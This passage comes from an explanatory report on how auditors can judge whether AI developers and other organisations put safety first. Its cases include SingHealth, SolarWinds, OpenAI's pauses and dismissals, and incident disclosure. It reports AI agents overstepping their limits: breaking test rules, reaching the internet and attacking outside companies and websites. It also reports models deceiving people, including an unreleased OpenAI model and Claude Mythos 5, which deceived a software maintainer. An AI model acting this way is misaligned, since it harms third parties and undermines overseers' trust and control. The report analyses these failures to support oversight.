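Developers can have legitimate reasons for revising a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient, and that companies might update the policies as they learned more about the risks. An auditor therefore has to check when a framework changed and whether the change made it stricter or weaker.

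OpenAI revised its framework on April 15, 2025, and released its o3 model the next day. The revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A critic could object that this lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI had concluded that o3 was below the risk level at which its strictest requirements applied, so despite the suspicious-looking timing, the model probably did not need the new clause.

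Anthropic's revision of May 2025 is closer to the case an auditor should worry about. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply to the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later worked on the Hugging Face study, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements at the last minute. In Anthropic's favor, it had not established that Opus 4 required this standard and said it was applying it as a precaution. An email in which the security team reported that it could not meet the old standard in time would support Greenblatt's reading, while a draft of the change from several months earlier would weaken it.

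By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost." Both sides could be right, because a pledge that depends on competitors may be sensible for each company and still leave none of them obliged to stop.

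The same companies tightened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. An auditor should therefore compare the old and new versions clause by clause and check which clauses applied to the next model due for release. xAI needs a different check because it has no known procedure linking a failed threshold to a release decision. It would therefore have had little reason to loosen its thresholds, and an auditor should not give it credit for leaving them unchanged.

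Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all three made their support conditional on agreement among several companies and countries, and that none had promised to move first.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Within weeks, OpenAI decided on its own to pause some reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful results. It announced the two-week pause on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework.

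Outsiders cannot easily judge how much OpenAI sacrificed. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described a narrower pause in its headline. An auditor would need a list of every large training run in progress on August 17, with the dates each one stopped and resumed.

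OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The third decision was to shelve a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in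 November.

Skeptics saw other motives for slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September, between the two pauses, that Altman had talked to employees about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui noted that OpenAI was under pressure from resignations and former researchers' warnings. It was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so a company could present a pause caused by a shortage as caution. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this, and its records of chip use would show whether it did.

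### Strong priorities or late discovery?

A delay for safety can mean that a company puts safety first, that it overlooked a preventable problem until it had no choice but to stop, or both. Companies naturally emphasize the first explanation in press releases. The following records help an auditor distinguish between the two.

| Record | Evidence of strong priorities | Evidence of another explanation |
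|---|---|---|
| First report of the problem | Staff reported it shortly before the delay | Staff had reported it months earlier |
| Test plan | A scheduled test found it, with a pass mark set in advance | An outage or an outside victim exposed it |
| Schedule from before the problem | The delay disrupted a launch or a promise to customers | The company already expected a gap or a shortage of chips |
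| Computing records | Chips went to safety work or stood idle | Chips went to products or other training |
| Conditions for restarting | Managers wrote them first and then met them | Managers wrote them afterward or dropped them |
| Earlier incidents | The problem was new | An earlier fix had failed |

As far as Hugging Face is concerned, the August pause seems to reflect late discovery. Staff had seen agents break the rules in late May, but OpenAI did not stop the test until July, after the agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's response to Astra is better evidence of strong priorities, because it acted on preliminary results before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

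The failure that led to the September pause is a repeat finding, because agents had already reached the internet against the rules in May and July, and OpenAI had promised in August to secure its research systems. Yet OpenAI reacted much more strongly in September than on June 27, when the test continued. The September model may also have found a route that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. An auditor would compare the technical causes of the three failures and measure the hours between the first alert in September and the order to stop.

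Of the three decisions, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI can put safety first, because the company gave up a planned release after its own tests and before any reported harm. The evidence would be weaker if GPT-6.2 Astra was already nearly ready and would soon have replaced the shelved model anyway. The auditor should check the schedule for both models, and whether the later one met the same pass marks on the same tests. Training records might also show that the deception had appeared months earlier, in which case researchers could have dealt with it before the final tests caught it.

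OpenAI's new rules should make such questions easier to answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called a full safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence about risk, an "aspirational north star." The auditor should first request the document that supported the October 1 restart. Staff could write such a document to justify a restart that executives had already ordered, so the auditor should compare its editing history with the messages that scheduled the restart. The auditor should also ask whether any run has stayed stopped because its documentation was not good enough.

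## Checking whether staff can speak up and the company corrects itself

If staff keep quiet about problems, an auditor has no warnings to trace, and the records of alerts and exceptions may look tidy. The auditor therefore has to check whether staff tell managers about problems, and whether the company then tells customers, governments and the public. A company can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, Microsoft's engineers knew their explanation of the stolen key was wrong, but the company left its public statement uncorrected for months.

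### What staff saw at SingHealth

The hackers who stole SingHealth's patient records in 2018 were mainly looking for the Singaporean prime minister's records. A separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran SingHealth's computers and handled its security incidents. The government appointed a four-member Committee of Inquiry under a retired judge, Richard Magnus. The other members came from a security firm, a healthcare company and the national trade union congress, according to the *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days, mostly in public.

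The law blog barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces the committee's summary of events. IT administrators at IHiS first noticed unauthorized logins on June 11, 2018, and saw more suspicious activity on June 12, 13 and 26. The attacker obtained a login for the patient database on June 26 and copied records from June 27 until July 4, when an administrator spotted strange queries and blocked them with colleagues' help. Senior managers at IHiS did not hear of the activity until July 9, 28 days after administrators first noticed it. They told Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and SingHealth's leaders the next day.

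Ernest Tan, the manager responsible for reporting incidents, had received several warnings. One message in a staff chat group read "attacker is already in our network," according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018). On July 6 Tan replied, "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night." He was under added strain because his mother had gone into the hospital that day. According to HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry*, he testified that raising the alarm would simply have brought more work and pressure from his bosses.

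The committee accepted that Tan had delayed because of this pressure. It also found evidence that people hesitated to escalate because a false alarm would not reflect well on them. Cher reports in *Consequences of negative workplace culture can be downright catastrophic* that Tan's supervisor had similarly said that whoever sounded the alarm "may look bad."

Tan sent his message two days after the theft had ended. It helps explain why the authorities heard so late, and that delay still mattered because they found more malicious activity on July 19. The failure to report between June 11 and June 26 did more harm, and it probably came more from ignorance than from fear. Tan and SingHealth's information security officer both misunderstood what counted as a security incident. The officer made no effort to find out what the warnings meant and left the decision to Tan. The administrators had no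 framework for reporting incidents and did not know that they had to involve the Cyber Security Agency.

An auditor should separate these causes because they need different remedies. Training would have helped the administrators, but a manager who expects every report to lead to exhausting hours of work may stay quiet even if he knows the rules.

The committee put much of the responsibility on leaders. According to MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), it wanted boards and chief executives, not technical staff, to decide how to balance security against cost and operations. SingHealth's own managers had no view of their cybersecurity risks and depended entirely on IHiS. The committee praised frontline staff for their initiative but said "a blanket of middle management mistakes" had smothered it. Shashi Jayakumar, a security scholar, went further in RSIS's *SingHealth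 Cyber Attack* (2019) and saw "a culture of complacency" at both organizations. The best support for that view is that IHiS mismanaged the repair of weak administrator passwords and other flaws that testers had found in early 2017, before the attack.

*IT agency involved in SingHealth cyber attack fires 2 staff* (Lee, 2019) reports that IHiS dismissed Tan and the leader of a server team, demoted the security officer, and fined seven managers, including its chief executive. The agency also sent letters of commendation to three employees who had gone beyond their duties. Fining the leaders made it harder for them to blame everything on a subordinate. The dismissals show staff that they must report, but they also give an employee who has already kept quiet for a week more to lose by owning up. An auditor should ask what happened to the last few people who reported something late.

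### Internal messages and public statements at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that protects investors, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what they had told the public before and after the attack that came to light in 2020. The case relied on comparing the company's public claims with its internal documents. The Security Statement on its website described good practices, such as strong passwords and strict limits on access, but staff had been much less positive inside the company. In its announcement of the lawsuit, the SEC quoted an engineer's 2018 warning that the remote access system was "not very secure" and a presentation in which Brown wrote that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state."

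In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement proceed. According to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he considered the company's other pre-attack statements too vague to mislead investors and found nothing misleading in its first notices to shareholders about the attack. He also ruled that the SEC could not use its rules on accounting controls to police cybersecurity.

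The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On November 20 the SEC dropped the remaining claims for good, on the sole condition that the defendants not sue over the litigation, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In its notice, SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency explained only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion." No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, so neither side can cite the outcome as proof.

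The SEC would have had difficulty winning, because it needed to show that the defendants had deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that SolarWinds had published it for customers nearly a year before the company had any public investors. An auditor has an easier task, because customers rely on security statements too, and an auditor can report that a statement was wrong without proving what anyone intended.

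Internal warnings and public statements are hard to compare because they often differ in scope. Engineers write about the part of the system that worries them, often when they want money to fix it, while a public statement usually describes the whole company. An internal complaint about one server does not contradict a claim that most staff use strong passwords. The auditor has to match documents by date, subject and scope, and find out whether the person who approved the statement had seen the internal warning.

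| What the auditor finds | How to read it |
|---|---|
| The person who approved the statement had already read that it was wrong | Strong evidence that the company misled outsiders |
| Staff had contradicted the statement, but the person who approved it did not know | Weak internal candor, or a careless approval process |
| The statement was true at first and later became false | The time the company took to correct it matters most |
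| Staff criticized one system, and the statement covers the whole company | Weak evidence unless the system is critical |
| The statement is too vague to be wrong | No contradiction, but no useful information for customers either |

A company can game the comparison most easily by publishing only general assurances, as the last row describes, because it can then never contradict itself. The auditor should therefore count how many of the company's public claims are specific enough to check.

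According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, and that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses in case the documents made them liable. The people who raised this fear had an interest in limiting their own liability, and the fear is not evidence that anyone documented less. But it is plausible, and an auditor could cause the same harm by quoting the company's frankest memo as the most damaging evidence in the final report, because staff would then write less frankly.

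The best protection is to judge managers by what they did after reading the memo. A blunt assessment that led to repairs is a sign of good culture, and the auditor should say so. The auditor can also compare written risk assessments from before and after a lawsuit or leak. If they became shorter and vaguer while the systems stayed the same, staff have probably moved frank discussion to phone calls.

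### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2026 dismissals

Under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees who criticized the company, or refused to accept a clause against doing so, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. A few days after the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. The next month, current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn about risks. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

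Those terms no longer apply, but the question of whether staff can speak up arose again on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it added, without giving details, that an investigation had established this and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

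The researchers deny any misconduct and describe three different situations:

- **Korbak** had been a point of contact for METR during its study of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.
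- **Wang** says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and reported it within minutes.

*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the three fired researchers sent an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8, warning that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." The headline of Dent (2026), *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also describes a dispute over the dismissals rather than a settled case of retaliation.

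Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A developer has to protect its secrets, and an employee can care sincerely about safety and still share something improperly. OpenAI may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the information it wants to protect. But it has given a single general reason for what the researchers describe as three unrelated events. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three authors who support AI whistleblowers, notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with an outside evaluator. The timing is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of motive.

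An auditor with access to internal records could learn much more. The useful records are the rules on outside contacts that applied when the conversations took place, any instructions the researchers had received about METR, and evidence of when and how the investigation began. The auditor should also check how OpenAI treated product or sales staff who had made similar mistakes. The dismissals would look like retaliation if those staff had usually received a warning, but the company's explanation would be much stronger if it had fired them too.

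Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will avoid all of them. This would make the company harder to audit, since one of the people it dismissed had been helping outside investigators. A clear written list of what staff may tell evaluators, with examples, would repair some of the damage.

### Whistleblower laws and company policies

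California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier AI developers since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their directors and officers every quarter.

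These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. The list of people to whom an employee can report also does not include private evaluators such as METR. The three researchers might have counted as covered employees, but sharing information with METR would not by itself have been a protected report.

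The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they may report to the authorities without first telling the company. An employer that treats someone badly after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive's main gap is that it covers only reports of legal breaches, and a developer can take serious risks without breaking the law.

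Company policies can go further than either law, but a good policy doesn't guarantee that staff who speak up will be treated well. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute assessed whistleblowing policies separately from companies' reporting culture and record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, which they considered a weakness even though nobody had reported an incident there. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the October dismissals.

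An auditor should read the severance agreements that people signed, because a generous policy on the website may conflict with a clause in the contract. Comparing agreements from before and after a new policy will show whether the company changed its terms or only its public description of them.

### How quickly developers disclose incidents

OpenAI did not learn of the June 2026 breach of Services Australia's Medicare data portal until August, so the first weeks of its delay in telling Australia's government point to weak monitoring rather than concealment. After learning of the breach, the company took at least ten days, and perhaps almost six weeks, to alert the government, which it did on September 10. This second delay is the evidence about candor. Investigating first would justify some of it, but OpenAI could have told the government what it suspected within a day. According to Information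 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

OpenAI may have known about another incident for longer. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter of September 9 asking why the company had not disclosed that its agents had taken over a German website. The letter cites outside researchers, who suggested that OpenAI knew about the problem by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI acted on the problem without disclosing it. Koch's commentary quotes Altman as conceding that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

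On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will report publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
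| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed deadline, though OpenAI may publish an early notice |

An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. The deadlines are an improvement, because the earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October. They also cover many events too small for mandatory reporting rules such as California's.

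The Medicare breach, however, would probably have gone on the slow track because it involved a third party. So the cases that outsiders most need to hear about have no deadline. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since publishing details before a victim has fixed the flaw could invite more attacks. That justifies delaying the public report, but not the warning to the victim. An auditor should record separately when the victim was told and when the report was published, and measure both delays from the day an employee first flagged the case. Otherwise a company could delay choosing a track and still meet every deadline.

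An incident in July 2026 similarly tested Anthropic's candor. During an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and deceived its maintainer. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." The institute published its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the same month. It reported that nobody was harmed and that, when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real person did not make attacks less frequent.

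Anthropic's wording is blunter than that of OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic had less to lose by being candid. The institute had run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, so Anthropic was not solely responsible, and the institute could have published the facts whatever Anthropic did. A company reveals more about its habits when it discloses something that nobody else knows. Anthropic came closer to that in August, when it disclosed the fourth incident that its staff had found while collecting transcripts, although METR was about to receive those transcripts.

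An auditor with two accounts can compare them and note what each omits. If only the company's account exists, the auditor should ask the victim for the date and text of the first notice.

### Interviews, traced concerns and public statements

Confidential interviews work best when auditors ask about specific events. Most people will say yes when asked whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. They find it harder to give a stock answer about the last time they disagreed with a safety decision, whom they told and what happened next. The auditor can also describe a realistic alert and ask whether it is reportable and whom they would call at night. Tan and the security officer at SingHealth might well have failed that exercise if tested months before the attack.

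About 30 interviews with randomly chosen staff are enough to detect a common problem. If managers have discouraged one employee in ten from reporting something, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only half of those employees would admit it, the chance of hearing about it is about 79%. The auditor should also interview people who handle alerts and people who left in the past year. Former staff have less to fear, though some will hold grudges. A company can coach its staff on what to say, but the auditor may notice when several people use the same phrases.

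The second check follows about 20 concerns from beginning to end. The auditor draws them at random from the hotline, chat channels, repair tickets and exit interviews, and then takes these steps:

1. Record when the employee raised the concern, when it reached someone who could act, and what that person decided.
2. Find out whether anyone told the employee the outcome and gave a reason.
3. Look for evidence that the company carried out any promised change.
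4. Check the employee's reviews, pay and assignments over the following year, and whether the person is still there.

The auditor should interpret the numbers in the last step carefully. Suppose that 4 of the 20 employees have left, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. At the colleagues' rate, two departures would be expected, and four or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The auditor should treat this result as a reason to interview the four people, not as proof of retaliation.

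A sample of recorded concerns misses those that employees never raised or managers never wrote down. To find some of these, the auditor can pick several known incidents and ask everyone involved when they first suspected a problem. A company could also fill its hotline with trivial complaints that it resolves quickly, so the auditor should sample serious and minor concerns separately.

For the third check, the auditor collects every specific claim the company made about security or safety over the past year, in places such as model reports, blog posts, testimony and sales documents. The auditor compares each claim with internal findings on the same subject from the same weeks, then lists the claims that staff knew to be wrong and measures how long the company took to correct each one. Drafts of the public statements can show whether someone removed an unfavorable sentence and who asked for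 the change.

### Why more reported incidents can be a good sign

A company that starts taking these checks seriously will probably report more incidents than before, even if its systems are no worse, because better monitoring catches more problems and staff report more of them when it is safer to do so. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) examined drug errors in two hospitals and found that nursing teams with more open managers tended to have higher recorded error rates, apparently because their members were more willing to discuss mistakes. The study was small, but it is a good reason not to reward a low incident count.

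The number of disclosed incidents can also rise because a company is becoming more dangerous. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but most dated from May or June, so part of the increase came from reporting older events. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents reflected both models improving faster than the company expected and things it could have done better internally.

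An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by looking at who discovered the incidents and how serious they were. Suppose a developer records 20 incidents one year and 60 the next, while the number found by outsiders falls from 8 to 6. The share that the company missed has fallen from 40% to 10%. If most of the new reports are also near misses that staff caught early, the increase is good news. The increase would be bad news if harmful incidents had risen just as fast, or if the company's agents were doing about as much work as before and staff had no new ways to detect or report problems.

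## Weighing the evidence and reaching a judgement

An auditor who completes these checks will have a long list of good and bad findings. Before turning them into a judgment, the auditor needs to know how closely each finding is associated with later failure. Incident reviews are a poor guide to this because they cover only organizations where something has already gone wrong.

### Why incident reviews exaggerate warning signs

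Equifax had no complete inventory of its software, but this alone does not show that a missing inventory is a warning sign, because many companies that nobody has broken into may lack one too. Looking only at breached companies creates selection bias, an error caused by choosing unrepresentative cases. The Senate investigators partly avoided it by comparing Equifax with two competitors. Equifax differed from them in lacking a complete inventory, but not in lacking a certificate policy.

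Companies choose their own cases in a similar way. Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2024), in *I don't think we're there yet*, interviewed 34 security practitioners and found that deciding which incidents to learn from was a critical step. They cite earlier research which found that companies reviewed high-impact incidents and potentially missed the lessons of smaller ones. An auditor who asks a company for its past reviews will therefore mostly see reviews of high-impact incidents.

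Knowing the outcome also distorts a reviewer's judgment, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those who had learned that the British won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still could not disregard it.

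Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with a story about a physician who went ahead with a risky heart operation. Students rated the decision more favorably when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. A reviewer of Microsoft's halt to key rotation could overestimate how likely a theft had looked in 2021, and could also judge the halt more harshly because a theft followed.

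An auditor who works before any disaster has an advantage over incident reviewers, because there is no known outcome to bias the auditor's judgement. The advantage shrinks if the auditor starts from a list of Microsoft's failings and looks for matches.

A large breach does not always lead to a harsh verdict. In 2025 attackers deceived an overseas company that ran a contact center for the airline Qantas, and the breach affected about 5 million Australians. In July 2026, after almost a year of preliminary inquiries, the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, reported that it had found no omissions or failings in the steps Qantas took to protect the information. The airline had audited the contact center, made sure the agents there received security training, and set up processes for destroying or anonymizing data it no longer needed. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, did not think the evidence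 pointed to a likely breach of privacy law and decided against a full investigation.

The decision shows that the number of victims is a poor guide to an organization's conduct. The intrusion that led to the verdict on Microsoft reached the mailboxes of only a few hundred people. The decision does not prove that Qantas has a good security culture, because the regulator assessed whether the company had complied with the law, relied on information and documents that Qantas supplied, and stopped at the preliminary stage.

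### Do surveys and security measures predict harm?

Better evidence comes from studies that measure organizations first and then record what happens. Most of these studies look at safety climate, which is how much priority employees think their organization really gives to safety. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, and it is the closest thing to safety culture that they have tested on a large scale.

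A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that surveyed workers before counting injuries from those that surveyed them afterward. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2019) combined more studies but looked only at individual workers' perceptions. The table gives both papers' results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A negative figure means a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

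| Relationship | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared climate and later injuries | −0.24 | Beus and colleagues, 11 results |
| Injuries and later shared climate | −0.29 | Beus and colleagues, 10 results |
| Perceived management commitment and later injuries | −0.30 | Beus and colleagues, 10 results |
| One worker's view of the climate and accidents or injuries | −0.14 | Jiang and colleagues, 47 samples |
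| One worker's view of the climate and safe behavior | 0.49 | Jiang and colleagues, 86 samples |

Safety climate surveys predict injuries, but weakly. Injuries also affect the survey results, because workers think worse of their employer's priorities after someone gets hurt. An auditor who surveys staff soon after an incident may be measuring their reaction to it.

The correlation also varied around its average of −0.24. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true value could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the workplace, so in some places a good climate may not predict fewer injuries. The correlation for perceived management commitment was more consistent, with a range of −0.41 to −0.18, which supports asking staff what their leaders do when safety conflicts with production. Predictions were also weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which is a reason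 not to rely on an old survey.

The much stronger link with safe behavior is weaker evidence than it seems, because workers often report their own behavior, and someone who is happy with the company may rate everything highly. For accidents, Jiang and colleagues found a weaker link when the survey came before the accidents. But both teams cite an audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses in the United States go unreported. If workers report less where the climate is poor, as Edmondson's nurses apparently did, the link with reported accidents would understate how useful surveys are.

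Culture is only one influence on behavior. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that workers' safety knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to safe behavior, closely followed by safety climate. At SingHealth, some staff failed to report the attack because they did not know the rules.

There is even less evidence that changing a culture prevents accidents. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* included 11 studies on climate and norms, but none that tested safety culture as a way to reduce accidents. A one-year study of factory workers, *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, warns that survey scores and behavior may not change by the same amount.

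Similar questionnaires exist for security, but they have been tested less. Lane (2026), in *Cyber Culture Metrics*, presented one to Australian security leaders. It asks five questions on each of six subjects, including leadership and whether people feel safe reporting problems. Lane based it on published models and tried out the wording in AI-assisted interviews with invented staff members. Those steps can make the questions clearer, but they do not show that companies with low scores suffer more breaches.

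Technical measures have done better at predicting incidents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used 258 features that outsiders can observe, such as misconfigured servers and spam from an organization's network. Their model flagged about 90% of the organizations that later had a reported incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to insurance questionnaires with their records of incidents. It found that companies that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident. The broker sells related services, and companies that patch quickly probably do other things well too. Even so, both results support checking how fast a company fixes known problems. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of bonus formulas, refused budget requests or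 promotion criteria, so an auditor has to justify examining them by reasoning alone.

### How much one sign should change a judgment

In an example with invented numbers, 9 of 10 breached companies had left a serious audit finding open, as had 6 of 10 similar companies without a breach. The likelihood ratio for an open finding is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A reviewer who studied only the breached companies would see open findings at almost all of them and might think this sign decisive.

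The auditor begins with a prior, an estimate made before looking for the sign. If 20% of similar companies suffer a breach over some period, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of about 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375).

| What the auditor finds | Odds | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One sign | 0.375 | 27% |
| Three independent signs | 0.84 | 46% |
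| Three signs that always occur together | 0.375 | 27% |
| One sign looked for and absent | 0.06 | 6% |

The auditor can multiply the odds by 1.5 three times if the three signs are independent, meaning that having one makes the others no more likely, both among breached companies and among those that weren't breached. Real signs often share a cause, like the overlapping grounds for the verdict on Microsoft. If the three always occur together, the second and third add no evidence beyond the first.

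In this example, not finding the sign tells auditors more than finding it. Only 1 in 10 breached companies lacked the sign, compared with 4 in 10 companies that were not breached, so a company without it has a 6% chance of a breach. Auditors should therefore record good results as carefully as bad ones.

The published research can also be expressed as likelihood ratios. If half of all workplaces had a poor climate and half had many injuries, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that 62% of the high-injury workplaces had a poor climate, compared with 38% of the rest. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Liu and colleagues' model has a ratio of 9, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to 69%.

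The final report should not give a calculated probability that the company deprioritizes security. Calculating it would require a list of companies whose priorities were already known by other means, and no such list exists. A list of breached companies is not a substitute, because careful companies also get hacked and careless ones sometimes escape by luck. The arithmetic is still useful for checking whether an auditor has treated a common sign as a rare one or counted one cause several times.

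### How the Baker Panel judged BP's refineries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the review panel, which reported in January 2007.

The panel's task was to assess safety culture and management at all five of BP's American refineries, not to find the cause of the explosion. The explosion happened at only one of them, so the panel could not simply work backward from it. This made its review much closer to an audit than the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft was.

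The panel also used several kinds of evidence. Its members visited the refineries and held public meetings nearby. The panel surveyed thousands of workers and interviewed hundreds of people, from operators to executives. Technical consultants examined the refineries' safety systems, and the panel's staff read BP's internal documents. If workers complained about overdue maintenance, the panel could compare their answers with the consultants' findings.

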